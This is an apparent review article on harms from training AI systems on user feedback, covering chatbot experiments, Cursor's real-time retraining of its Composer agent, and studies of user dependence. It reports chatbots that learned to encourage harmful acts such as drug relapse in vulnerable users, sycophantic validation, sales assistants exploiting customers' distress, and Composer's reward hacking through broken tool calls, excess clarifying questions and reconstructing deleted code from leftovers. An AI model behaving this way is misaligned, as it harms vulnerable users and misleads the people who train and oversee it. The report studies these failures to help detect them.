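Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users prefer sound advice. Each user came with notes, supposedly from earlier conversations, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the rest were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and no others.

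In one comparison, a version of the chatbot trained with 10% gameable users gave opposite advice in reply to the same message, depending on how the notes described the user. The message came from a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and asked whether a small dose would get him through the week at work. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take the drug. When they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it warned him against relapsing and offered to help him find other ways to cope.

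The researchers also asked this version to write out its reasoning. In the first case, it wrote that it needed to validate the man's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", although nobody had rewarded return visits. This is weak evidence of a strategy, because the instructions pushed the chatbot to keep looking for its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

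In further tests, where half the users were gameable, the researchers replaced the notes' mention of gullibility with a favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to encourage harm even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. When both groups opened with identical messages and the chatbot had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart, it gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

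A simple calculation shows why recognition matters so much when the group is small. Let p be the share of gameable users, g the rating points that harmful encouragement gains with them, and l the points it loses with everyone else. If the chatbot encourages every user, its average rating changes by

p × g − (1 − p) × l

Suppose encouraging a gameable user raises the rating by 3 points (g) and encouraging anyone else lowers it by 1 (l). If 2% of users are gameable, encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by 0.92 points, so training would discourage it. But a chatbot that can identify the 2% and encourage only them gains 3 points with each and loses nothing with the rest. If 50% of users are gameable, encouraging everyone raises the average by 1 point, so a chatbot could raise its ratings without telling users apart.

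### When the chatbot can't see what users want

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (*Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, 2026) tested what happens when users hide their wish for validation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, varying only the share who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Then they gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault.

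The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. This figure rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training population. Training without any validation-seekers left the figure unchanged. The model could still tell the two kinds of poster apart about as well as before, but it was more likely to side with both.

Users who asked for honesty hardly benefited. Across the versions trained with about 25% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 13 points when they made no request and by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong. In the calculation above, l was small because the chatbot seldom tried challenging users during training, so the reward seldom favored doing it.

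When Zhang and colleagues gave the chatbot each user's goal during training, it mostly learned to flatter the users seeking validation rather than everyone. It endorsed those users at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than the original model with users who had other goals. So when some users want flattery, training can make a chatbot slightly worse for everyone or much worse for a few, depending on what information it has about them. Memory features give a chatbot more of this information, which could make the second outcome more likely in a real product.

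### Why averages and standard tests miss it

Suppose 100,000 people each have one conversation with a chatbot, 2% of them are vulnerable, and the chatbot gives harmful replies to half of that group and nobody else. That makes 1,000 harmful conversations, which is 1% of the total but 50% of the conversations with vulnerable people. A reviewer who read 200 conversations at random would find about two harmful ones on average and might reasonably attribute them to chance.

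If each harmful reply scored 9 where an honest one would have scored 6, the average rating over all 100,000 people would rise by 0.03 points. An A/B test that compared average ratings would therefore show the harm as a tiny improvement, if it detected any change at all.

Tests with prepared prompts can miss the problem. Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests one. The other checks whether it praises a poem, argument or math solution more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences. Scores often barely changed even when every user in training was gameable, and they matched the original model's when 2% were. None of these tests includes a lonely person asking for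 permission to relapse, so they lack the cues that trigger the harmful behavior.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar with their less targeted chatbot. Its scores on a standard sycophancy test stayed within about 4 points of the original model's, but its endorsement of posters who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 points.

Williams and colleagues therefore advised developers to inspect outputs on the kinds of conversation used in training, which contain the cues, and to build tests for this specific problem. Only the company can do this, because outsiders don't have the conversations.

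Williams and Carroll have since worked at OpenAI on a way to make such checks before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the candidate model, and checks the new replies for misbehavior. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. That should be sensitive enough for many vulnerable groups. If the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania wrote as often as other people, and half the replies to them were harmful, they would receive about 70 harmful replies out of every 200,000 sent to all users.

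Recognizing a harmful reply is harder, since encouragement that suits one person may be dangerous for another. The method also replaces only one reply per conversation, so it could miss pressure that builds over several turns. Its estimates are also sometimes far off. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that one kind of misbehavior was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as they had predicted, mainly because the simulation didn't match the live product closely enough.

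### Why safety data and filters fell short

As a first remedy, Williams and Carroll's team in 2024 mixed examples of safe behavior into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when such examples made up 75% of the training data, but it did improve the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. A company relying on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked, even though the chatbot still encouraged addicts.

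The team also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and reject harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In the booking setting, the filter had access to the software error and was instructed to treat hiding such errors from the user as deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk people out of booking. A customer would eventually discover a false confirmation, but might never realize that a chatbot had steered them away from a trip they wanted.

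The filters failed in two ways. In the booking and advice settings, GPT-4o-mini often didn't recognize subtle steering, so harmful examples stayed in the training data. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained. If training consistently favors the more indulgent of two acceptable replies, it can presumably make the chatbot more indulgent than any example it has seen. A company would then have to check whether its approved examples tend toward indulgence overall, as well as whether each one is acceptable.

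Newer models are not necessarily good filters either. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether a sales assistant was using a customer's disclosed troubles to push an option. Without special training, the judges averaged at most 62% accuracy on test sets where guessing would score 50%. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability they hadn't seen in training.

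*RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the outcome of a chatbot's advice before collecting users' feedback. In the booking setting, before rating the conversation, users would learn that they had no ticket, so lying would no longer get the chatbot a good rating. The approach is less promising for dependence, because a simulator would have to predict how months of conversations affect someone's friendships or judgment.

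### Do simulated users resemble real ones?

The main objection to these experiments is that language models played the users, the chatbots were small, and the researchers designed the settings to reward harmful replies. Recent work supports the concern about simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and human users of AI agents and found that simulations underestimated the agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) concluded that simulations can suggest possible failures but don't reliably estimate how common they are.

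Williams and colleagues made no claim about how common the harm would be, but argued that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful replies, because the chatbot can learn to identify those users. People might reward such replies because they want validation, rate a reply before its effects appear, or can't see what the chatbot did. The team also cited a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human annotators' judgments taught models to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions. Real users' ratings of Claude conversations, discussed later, offer a more direct test of whether people reward chatbots for taking over their decisions.

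This reply is convincing that targeting can happen, but less so on how likely a company's training is to produce it. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are noisier than the simulated ones, and a real vulnerable minority may not share a cue as consistent as a note about gullibility. Companies' other rewards could also outweigh the gain from a few users.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested whether the result depends on the model and training method. They adapted the therapy, advice and political settings, made half the simulated users gameable, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. KTO had selected extreme cases from a large batch, but their method compared five replies to the same prompt, so a rare harmful reply was less likely to enter training.

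Some models still learned to exploit gameable users, but the effect of model size depended on the setting. Larger models did this less in therapy conversations (the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) and more in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72). The researchers attributed the difference between therapy and advice partly to differing cues. Larger models seemed to behave more cautiously when the instructions cast them as therapists and described the user as vulnerable, but they were also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone.

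That finding weakens the hope that bigger models will be safer by default, since real users seldom say that they are vulnerable. Safety training did help in therapy conversations, where two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. But Eshuijs and colleagues couldn't reliably use a model's replies before feedback training to predict how harmful it would become. Their largest model was also far smaller than today's leading commercial models.

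Jiang and colleagues tested recent commercial models, but they gave them a hidden sales goal and did no feedback training. Of 15 models, 14 followed the goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to push it. In one case, an airline assistant recommended a $150 voucher over a $420 refund because the customer's money was tight. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. Many current models can therefore exploit a weakness that someone reveals, but no one has tested whether training on real users' feedback would teach them to do so unprompted.

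None of these experiments shows a chatbot making anyone dependent. Williams and colleagues wrote overreliance into the vulnerable users' notes from the start, so the chatbot could exploit it. Each conversation lasted only one or two turns, which was too short for the chatbot to create dependence.

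## Cursor: a coding agent retrained every few hours

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, said it trains on real users partly because simulated users only approximate them. Its coding agent, Composer, edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explained that Cursor turns programmers' reactions to Composer into rewards and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. This appears to be the fastest cycle any company has described for an agent.

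SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build around the start of December 2026.

### How the cycle works

Cursor trains Composer mainly on simulated coding tasks. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but simulating how the programmer behaves is much harder. So Cursor added a second kind of training, which it calls real-time reinforcement learning.

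In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from people's sessions with the current version. It converts their reactions into rewards and uses these to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs automated tests to check whether the updated model does anything significantly worse than the previous version. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the updated model and starts again.

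Cursor retrains its agent every few hours because this kind of training works best on data from the version being updated, and each update makes the existing data slightly out of date. Jackson and colleagues warned that training on older data would increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

Cursor first used the method on Tab, its autocomplete feature, which handled over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gave a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

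0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours, even less than Composer's. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures imply that people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions, so in this case the selection loop seems to have made the product less intrusive.

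### What Cursor measured

Cursor also reported A/B test results for an earlier version of the agent, Composer 1.5. With real-time training, the agent's edits stayed in the programmer's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. Cursor didn't publish the sample size, the length of the test or the margins of error, so it's hard to judge how reliable the two smaller changes are.

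In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explained how Cursor measures similar outcomes when it tests the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. One measure, Keep Rate, is the fraction of the agent's code that remains after a set time. For another, a language model reads the programmer's next message and judges whether they were satisfied. They probably were if they move on to the next feature, but probably not if they paste in an error report. Heule and Katz did not say whether Cursor also trains on these measures.

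These are better signals than a thumbs-up, because programmers usually keep code only if it works. But they depend on how closely the programmer checks the code. Someone who has stopped reading the agent's code will leave more of it in place and complain less, at least until something breaks. Both measures would then improve while the programmer became more dependent.

In its account, Cursor doesn't report any measure of programmers' dependence or skill, such as whether they could still find a bug without Composer or whether they understood the code they kept.

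### Two ways to escape a penalty

Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward.

Suppose Composer gets a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and has a 20% chance of completing a difficult task. The expected reward for trying is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call gets no reward, which is better than −0.6. Training makes failed attempts less likely but doesn't discourage broken calls, so broken calls become more common on tasks where Composer would probably fail. This process doesn't require Composer to intend to cheat, although Jackson and colleagues described the broken calls as deliberate.

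Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken call would now earn −1, making an honest attempt the better choice again. Cursor didn't say how it discovered the problem.

The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behavior. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its reward but a question couldn't. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. With the same rewards, an edit with a 40% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.2, compared with 0 for a question.

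Programmers want an agent to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But Cursor said that a quirk in its reward function meant the incentive to ask instead of edit never reversed, so without a correction the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Staff caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function until the editing rate stabilized. Cursor hasn't said what the quirk was or published the new formula.

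Tab's reward was also zero when it showed no suggestion, so it could avoid the risk of a penalty by showing nothing. This worked as intended, since a programmer who gets no suggestion can keep typing. But a programmer who asks an agent for a change and gets another question still doesn't have the change.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time training, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores its data. But they argued that it's harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. They added that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model "by definition".

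That last step is true, but it assumes the reward is right, which is in dispute. The clarifying questions are also an awkward example for Cursor, because programmers could see that Composer was asking questions instead of editing, yet training kept rewarding the questions until staff noticed the falling editing rate.

Cursor has also caught its model cheating in simulated training, where no users could complain. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the deleted code from it. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode (turned compiled code back into a readable form) to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring tools. In both live and simulated training, a company seems most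 likely to catch a hack when someone is monitoring a measure that would reveal it.

Still, Cursor's argument is convincing for failures that people notice quickly. If Composer writes code that won't run, the programmer finds out and says so, and Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. But a security hole may stay hidden for six months, and by then Cursor could have released hundreds of newer versions of Composer.

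The argument is weakest when people welcome a change that harms them. Suppose Composer stops explaining its fixes and just makes them. Programmers would finish sooner, keep the edits and have less to complain about, so all three of Cursor's published measures could improve. But the programmers would also learn less about their own code, and no one would file a bug report because the product would seem better to them.

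Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, since people will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. This should help catch code that looks fine at first but fails later the same day. It wouldn't show whether a programmer's skills are fading, because the feedback would still be about the work.

### Live training since March 2026

Cursor's later accounts put much more emphasis on simulated tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how staff watched for unwanted habits in the model during simulated training and added rewards to correct them. One such habit was leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2.

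Cursor still uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to find weaknesses, and A/B tests to see which version people prefer, according to *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk by a Cursor engineer (Robinson, 2026). Cursor also tests when an agent should ask for clarification and when it should trust a decision the user has confirmed, a judgment that the second hack distorted. In July 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* announced a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including people's interactions with agents.

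That announcement also disclosed a flaw in CursorBench, one of the tests that Composer's five-hour updates had to pass. CursorBench was built largely from Cursor's own codebase, and Cursor had accidentally included an earlier copy of that codebase in the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on the test. Cursor said it had removed the data for future models.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* and *Introducing Grok 4.7* describe training on designed tasks, some of which take many hours. Neither these announcements nor Robinson's talk mentions the five-hour cycle, so it's unclear whether Cursor still uses it.

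Other developers have tried related methods. *Echo* (2026) describes a code-completion system that was trained on programmers' corrections to its suggestions, and its acceptance rate in the live product rose by 10 percentage points. A correction contains more information than a rejection because it includes what the programmer wanted instead. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes software for updating a coding agent from accepted and rejected responses, so a company would not have to build the whole system itself.

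*Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bug-finding agent for Cognition, another AI coding company, was trained to respond before users lost patience. The team recorded how long coworkers waited before switching away from an early version, then penalized slow responses according to the share of people who would already have left. Training for speed and accuracy together from the start could produce a model that was very fast but missed real bugs. Training for accuracy first worked better. The waiting times came from internal trials rather than customers, so this loop was slower and more contained than Cursor's.

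### Testing for slow harms

Suppose a company wants to watch programmers for 28 days to see whether a new version makes them more dependent. At one release every five hours, it would ship about 134 versions in that time (28 × 24 ÷ 5), so the tested version would be replaced long before the results came in. The company therefore couldn't test each release this way before shipping it unless it slowed to one release every 28 days.

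Each update's effect may also be too small to detect. Suppose every update raises dependence by 0.01 standard deviations. A company would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. After 134 such updates, the total increase would be 1.34 standard deviations, which the company could detect with about ten people per group. This example assumes that every update changes dependence in the same direction, which is a real possibility when one reward drives them all. If the direction were random, the total change would typically be only about 0.12 standard deviations.

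One option is to approve the reward and a permitted range of change, instead of each new version. The company could set a maximum rate of broken tool calls and a minimum share of requests that lead to an edit, and automatically stop any candidate outside those limits. Limits like these could have caught both of Composer's hacks within a few cycles. Regulators already approve ranges of change in advance for some medical software. The limits should apply to the total change since an approved version, because small changes between versions can add up to a large one. Even then, the limits cover only what the company thought to measure, and programmers could lose skill without any change in Composer's output.

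A company could also test the accumulated change at intervals. For example, every three months it could freeze the current version, randomly assign some programmers to use it for 28 days, and compare them with others using the last approved version, while continuing to release updates to everyone else. But if a harmful change arrived just after one freeze, testing wouldn't begin until the next freeze about 13 weeks later, and the results would take another four weeks. Most users would have the harmful change all that time.

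The third possibility is to keep a small, randomly chosen group on an old version for, say, six months while other users get the updates, then ask both groups to debug a program without help. Controlled trials already provide ways to measure skill loss from AI assistance. The comparison would measure the combined effect of up to about 880 updates, including changes that nobody thought to limit. But people kept on the old version might switch to another agent, which would make the result less clear. As in chatbot experiments, the old version may itself encourage dependence, so the company would also need to test some programmers who don't use an agent.

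If such a test found harm, the company would have to change the reward as well as restore an old version. Otherwise, training with the same reward would start moving the restored model in the same direction five hours later.

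## Whether these traits make people dependent: Claude conversations and controlled trials

In January 2026, researchers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, and two other institutions published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They looked through 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for ones that could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, but in a separate sample of rated conversations, those with at least a moderate risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained on these ratings could therefore end up favoring the behavior behind them.

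The simulations assumed that some users reward harmful replies. The Claude ratings come from real people but can't show that a chatbot's behavior made anyone dependent. Controlled trials can test this, and so far they suggest that warm chatbots increase attachment and that flattering ones make people more inclined to seek a chatbot's advice. The effects are mostly small, and using a warm chatbot for a month had no measurable effect on mental health.

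### What the Claude study measured

Sharma and colleagues rated conversations for three kinds of risk. A chatbot might distort someone's beliefs, for example by confirming a groundless suspicion that a neighbor is spying on them. A user might let the chatbot make value judgments for them, such as whether their partner is a bad person. Or a user might let it handle actions that ought to express their own values, as when they ask for a breakup message and send it word for word. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because they could seldom tell from a transcript what the person really valued or did afterward.

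The researchers also rated four conditions that could make such harm more likely: vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, treating it as an authority, and "reliance and dependency". The reliance rating comes closest to measuring dependence. A conversation counts as moderate if the user has trouble functioning without the chatbot or becomes distressed when it is unavailable, and as severe if they can't function without it. This would identify someone who tells Claude they need it to get through the day, but would miss a programmer who hasn't noticed that they've forgotten how to debug. The researchers don't consider losing a skill disempowering in itself; their example is people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

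To protect users' privacy, the team had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and described the behavior in the conversations of interest. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group. The researchers worked from these summaries. The quoted phrases in them are illustrations, not users' exact words.

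The ratings are approximate. Opus came within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first filter also kept only about 90% of the conversations that should have been rated moderate or severe, which would make the published rates slightly too low.

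### How common the risks were

The conversations took place between December 12 and 19, 2025. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rates of severe cases:

| What the model rated | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
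| Attachment | 1 in 1,200 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 300 |

Mild potential for each kind of distortion was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Meta's extra hearts had also come mostly from relationship support and companionship chats.

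If 1 in 2,500 conversations showed signs of severe reliance, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 40,000 such conversations daily. They would come from fewer than 40,000 people, since someone who can't function without a chatbot presumably talks to it often. If each person started 20 of these conversations a day, there would be 2,000 such people.

In the summary of one group of conversations with severe reliance, users asked whether to shower or eat first and worried about reaching their message limits. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user had lost other sources of support, because friends and family were absent or estranged or the user had rejected them. The chatbot might have displaced these people, or the user might have turned to it after losing them.

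A few conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of all conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then come back to say they regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

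The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer than ordinary ones. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months, so the new models can't fully explain it.

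A shift toward personal topics explains only part of the rise, because the rates also went up within the riskiest topics. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, people may have had less reason to rate technical conversations, which would leave a larger share of personal ones in the sample. A selection loop could also produce this rise, but the study doesn't show that it did.

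### What users rated highly

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all rated conversations. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions, and this held across subjects. The researchers did not compare ratings for reliance and dependency, so the result concerns users' approval of deference and validation more than their approval of dependence.

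Timing could explain a little of the gap. The overall thumbs-up rate averaged about 77% in the first seven months of the data and 83% in the next six, and flagged conversations also became more common over that time. If they were twice as common in the later months, timing alone would put their approval rate about one percentage point above average.

The thumbs-up rate was well below average in conversations with signs that the user had acted on the chatbot's advice or taken on its values. This is partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

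These results fit the earlier concern that people rate advice before they know how it will turn out. If someone gives a thumbs-up to a difficult message Claude drafted for them to send to their sister, that rating stays in the training data even if the sister takes it badly.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model, a reward model trained on comparisons between answers, would favor the same behavior. Anthropic had trained this one to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations in which the user invited the chatbot to take over, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best reply from sets of different sizes. Picking from larger sets did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. An ordinary preference model might therefore do little to counteract a reward based on users' thumbs-up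 ratings.

The distinction can be fine. In one example, a tired user with a report due hasn't eaten and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". The preference model scored a reply telling the user to eat, rest and then work for 45 minutes at 0.84. It scored a reply with much the same advice, but ending with a question about what seemed doable, at −0.14. Many people would prefer the first reply, and for a decision this small they would probably be right. The researchers also found that their classifier sometimes gave different labels to replies that didn't seem to differ.

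None of this shows that a trait caused dependence. Nobody randomly assigned people to a more directive version of Claude, so users who already wanted someone else to decide may have prompted the directive replies and then approved of them. Anthropic found that users usually asked for these answers and seldom objected to them. The researchers also analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether a person became more reliant from one month to the next.

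### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI followed people for long enough to look for such a change. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in mode and topic. The mode was text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and the topic was personal, non-personal or whatever the person liked.

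The engaging voice increased ChatGPT use to an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. Most of that difference is between voice and text, and some of it may reflect the time it takes to speak and listen.

The engaging voice did not appear to make people more emotionally dependent. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, which covered distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, people who used the engaging voice finished 0.11 points lower than those who used text, and people who used the neutral voice finished 0.07 points lower. Those who discussed personal topics finished 0.06 points lower than those who chose their own topics, but were lonelier by 0.03 points on a four-point scale. These differences are statistically significant but very small.

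The researchers also adjusted these results for how long each person used ChatGPT, which the voices themselves affected, so the results don't reflect random assignment alone. If a voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them more dependent, comparing people who talked for equally long leaves out that part of the harm. A company deciding whether to release a voice would need the total effect, including any that comes from extra use.

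The trial's most quoted result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Although the researchers accounted for how lonely and dependent people were at the start, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked more to ChatGPT because of the breakup.

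Across all groups, loneliness and time spent socializing both fell very slightly over the month. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused either change. The participants were also mostly light users, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. Nobody averaged more than 28 minutes, and the mean dependence score after the first week was only 1.45 out of 5. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

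### Chatbots that seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's warmth directly. A relationship-seeking chatbot, in their sense, jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences, and acts as if it cares about its relationship with the user. The team found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that corresponded to this behavior, and added more or less of it while the model was running:

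new activity = original activity + λ × (relationship-seeking direction)

The model behaves normally at λ = 0, very warmly at λ = 1, and coldly and formally at λ = −1. λ works like the dose in a drug trial, and users can't easily undo its effect by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics. The table gives the effects in points on 100-point scales:

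| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Emotional topics compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | no clear difference |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | no clear difference | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Warmth raised attachment, and people liked it. It also made them 6 points sadder when conversations ended. But the topic affected reliance about three times as much as warmth did. Reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acting on its advice or using information it had provided. Much of this reliance could be harmless.

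These figures compare warm versions with deliberately cold ones, so making an ordinary chatbot a little warmer would presumably have a smaller effect. Most effects were strongest at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28. If so, a company that tried slightly warmer candidates would probably see approval and attachment rise at first, then fall if it made the model too warm.

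In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Yet sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and it rose faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between liking and wanting, which also occurs in addiction, where people can want something more while enjoying it less. A short A/B test would measure a warm chatbot's appeal when it is highest and miss most of the change.

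The researchers found that 23% of participants grew sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would follow this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 given a warm version and emotional topics instead of a cold version and politics. But sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and people may be sad to say goodbye after a month of conversations without being dependent.

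The trial also tested behavior by giving participants the option at the end to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. People were most likely to say goodbye to moderately warm versions, but many also said goodbye to the coldest one, so the warm and cold groups did not clearly differ on average. Because the researchers had asked everyone to talk to the chatbot every weekday, the trial couldn't show whether warmth would make people use a chatbot more often.

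Warmth had no detectable effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being (0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05). It also had no clear effect on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, which is somewhat reassuring about memory features, at least for an average user over a month.

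### Companionship, loneliness and habit

Other evidence on companion chatbots is mixed. *CoMPASS* (2026), a paper on how chatbots respond to people who become extremely attached to them, cites a 2026 study in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Someone with nobody to talk to could benefit a lot from such a product and might reasonably keep using it.

Companion chatbots may also be less habit-forming than their reputation suggests. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The trial was small and participants were told what to do each day, so it is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion because they are lonely.

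A study much longer than any of the trials points toward harm. *Living with AI Companions*, published in September 2026, reports on a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because it went with less human contact. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to use a companion, and more than 60% of the original group didn't answer the second survey. About a quarter of those who did (108 people) had stopped using chatbots altogether.

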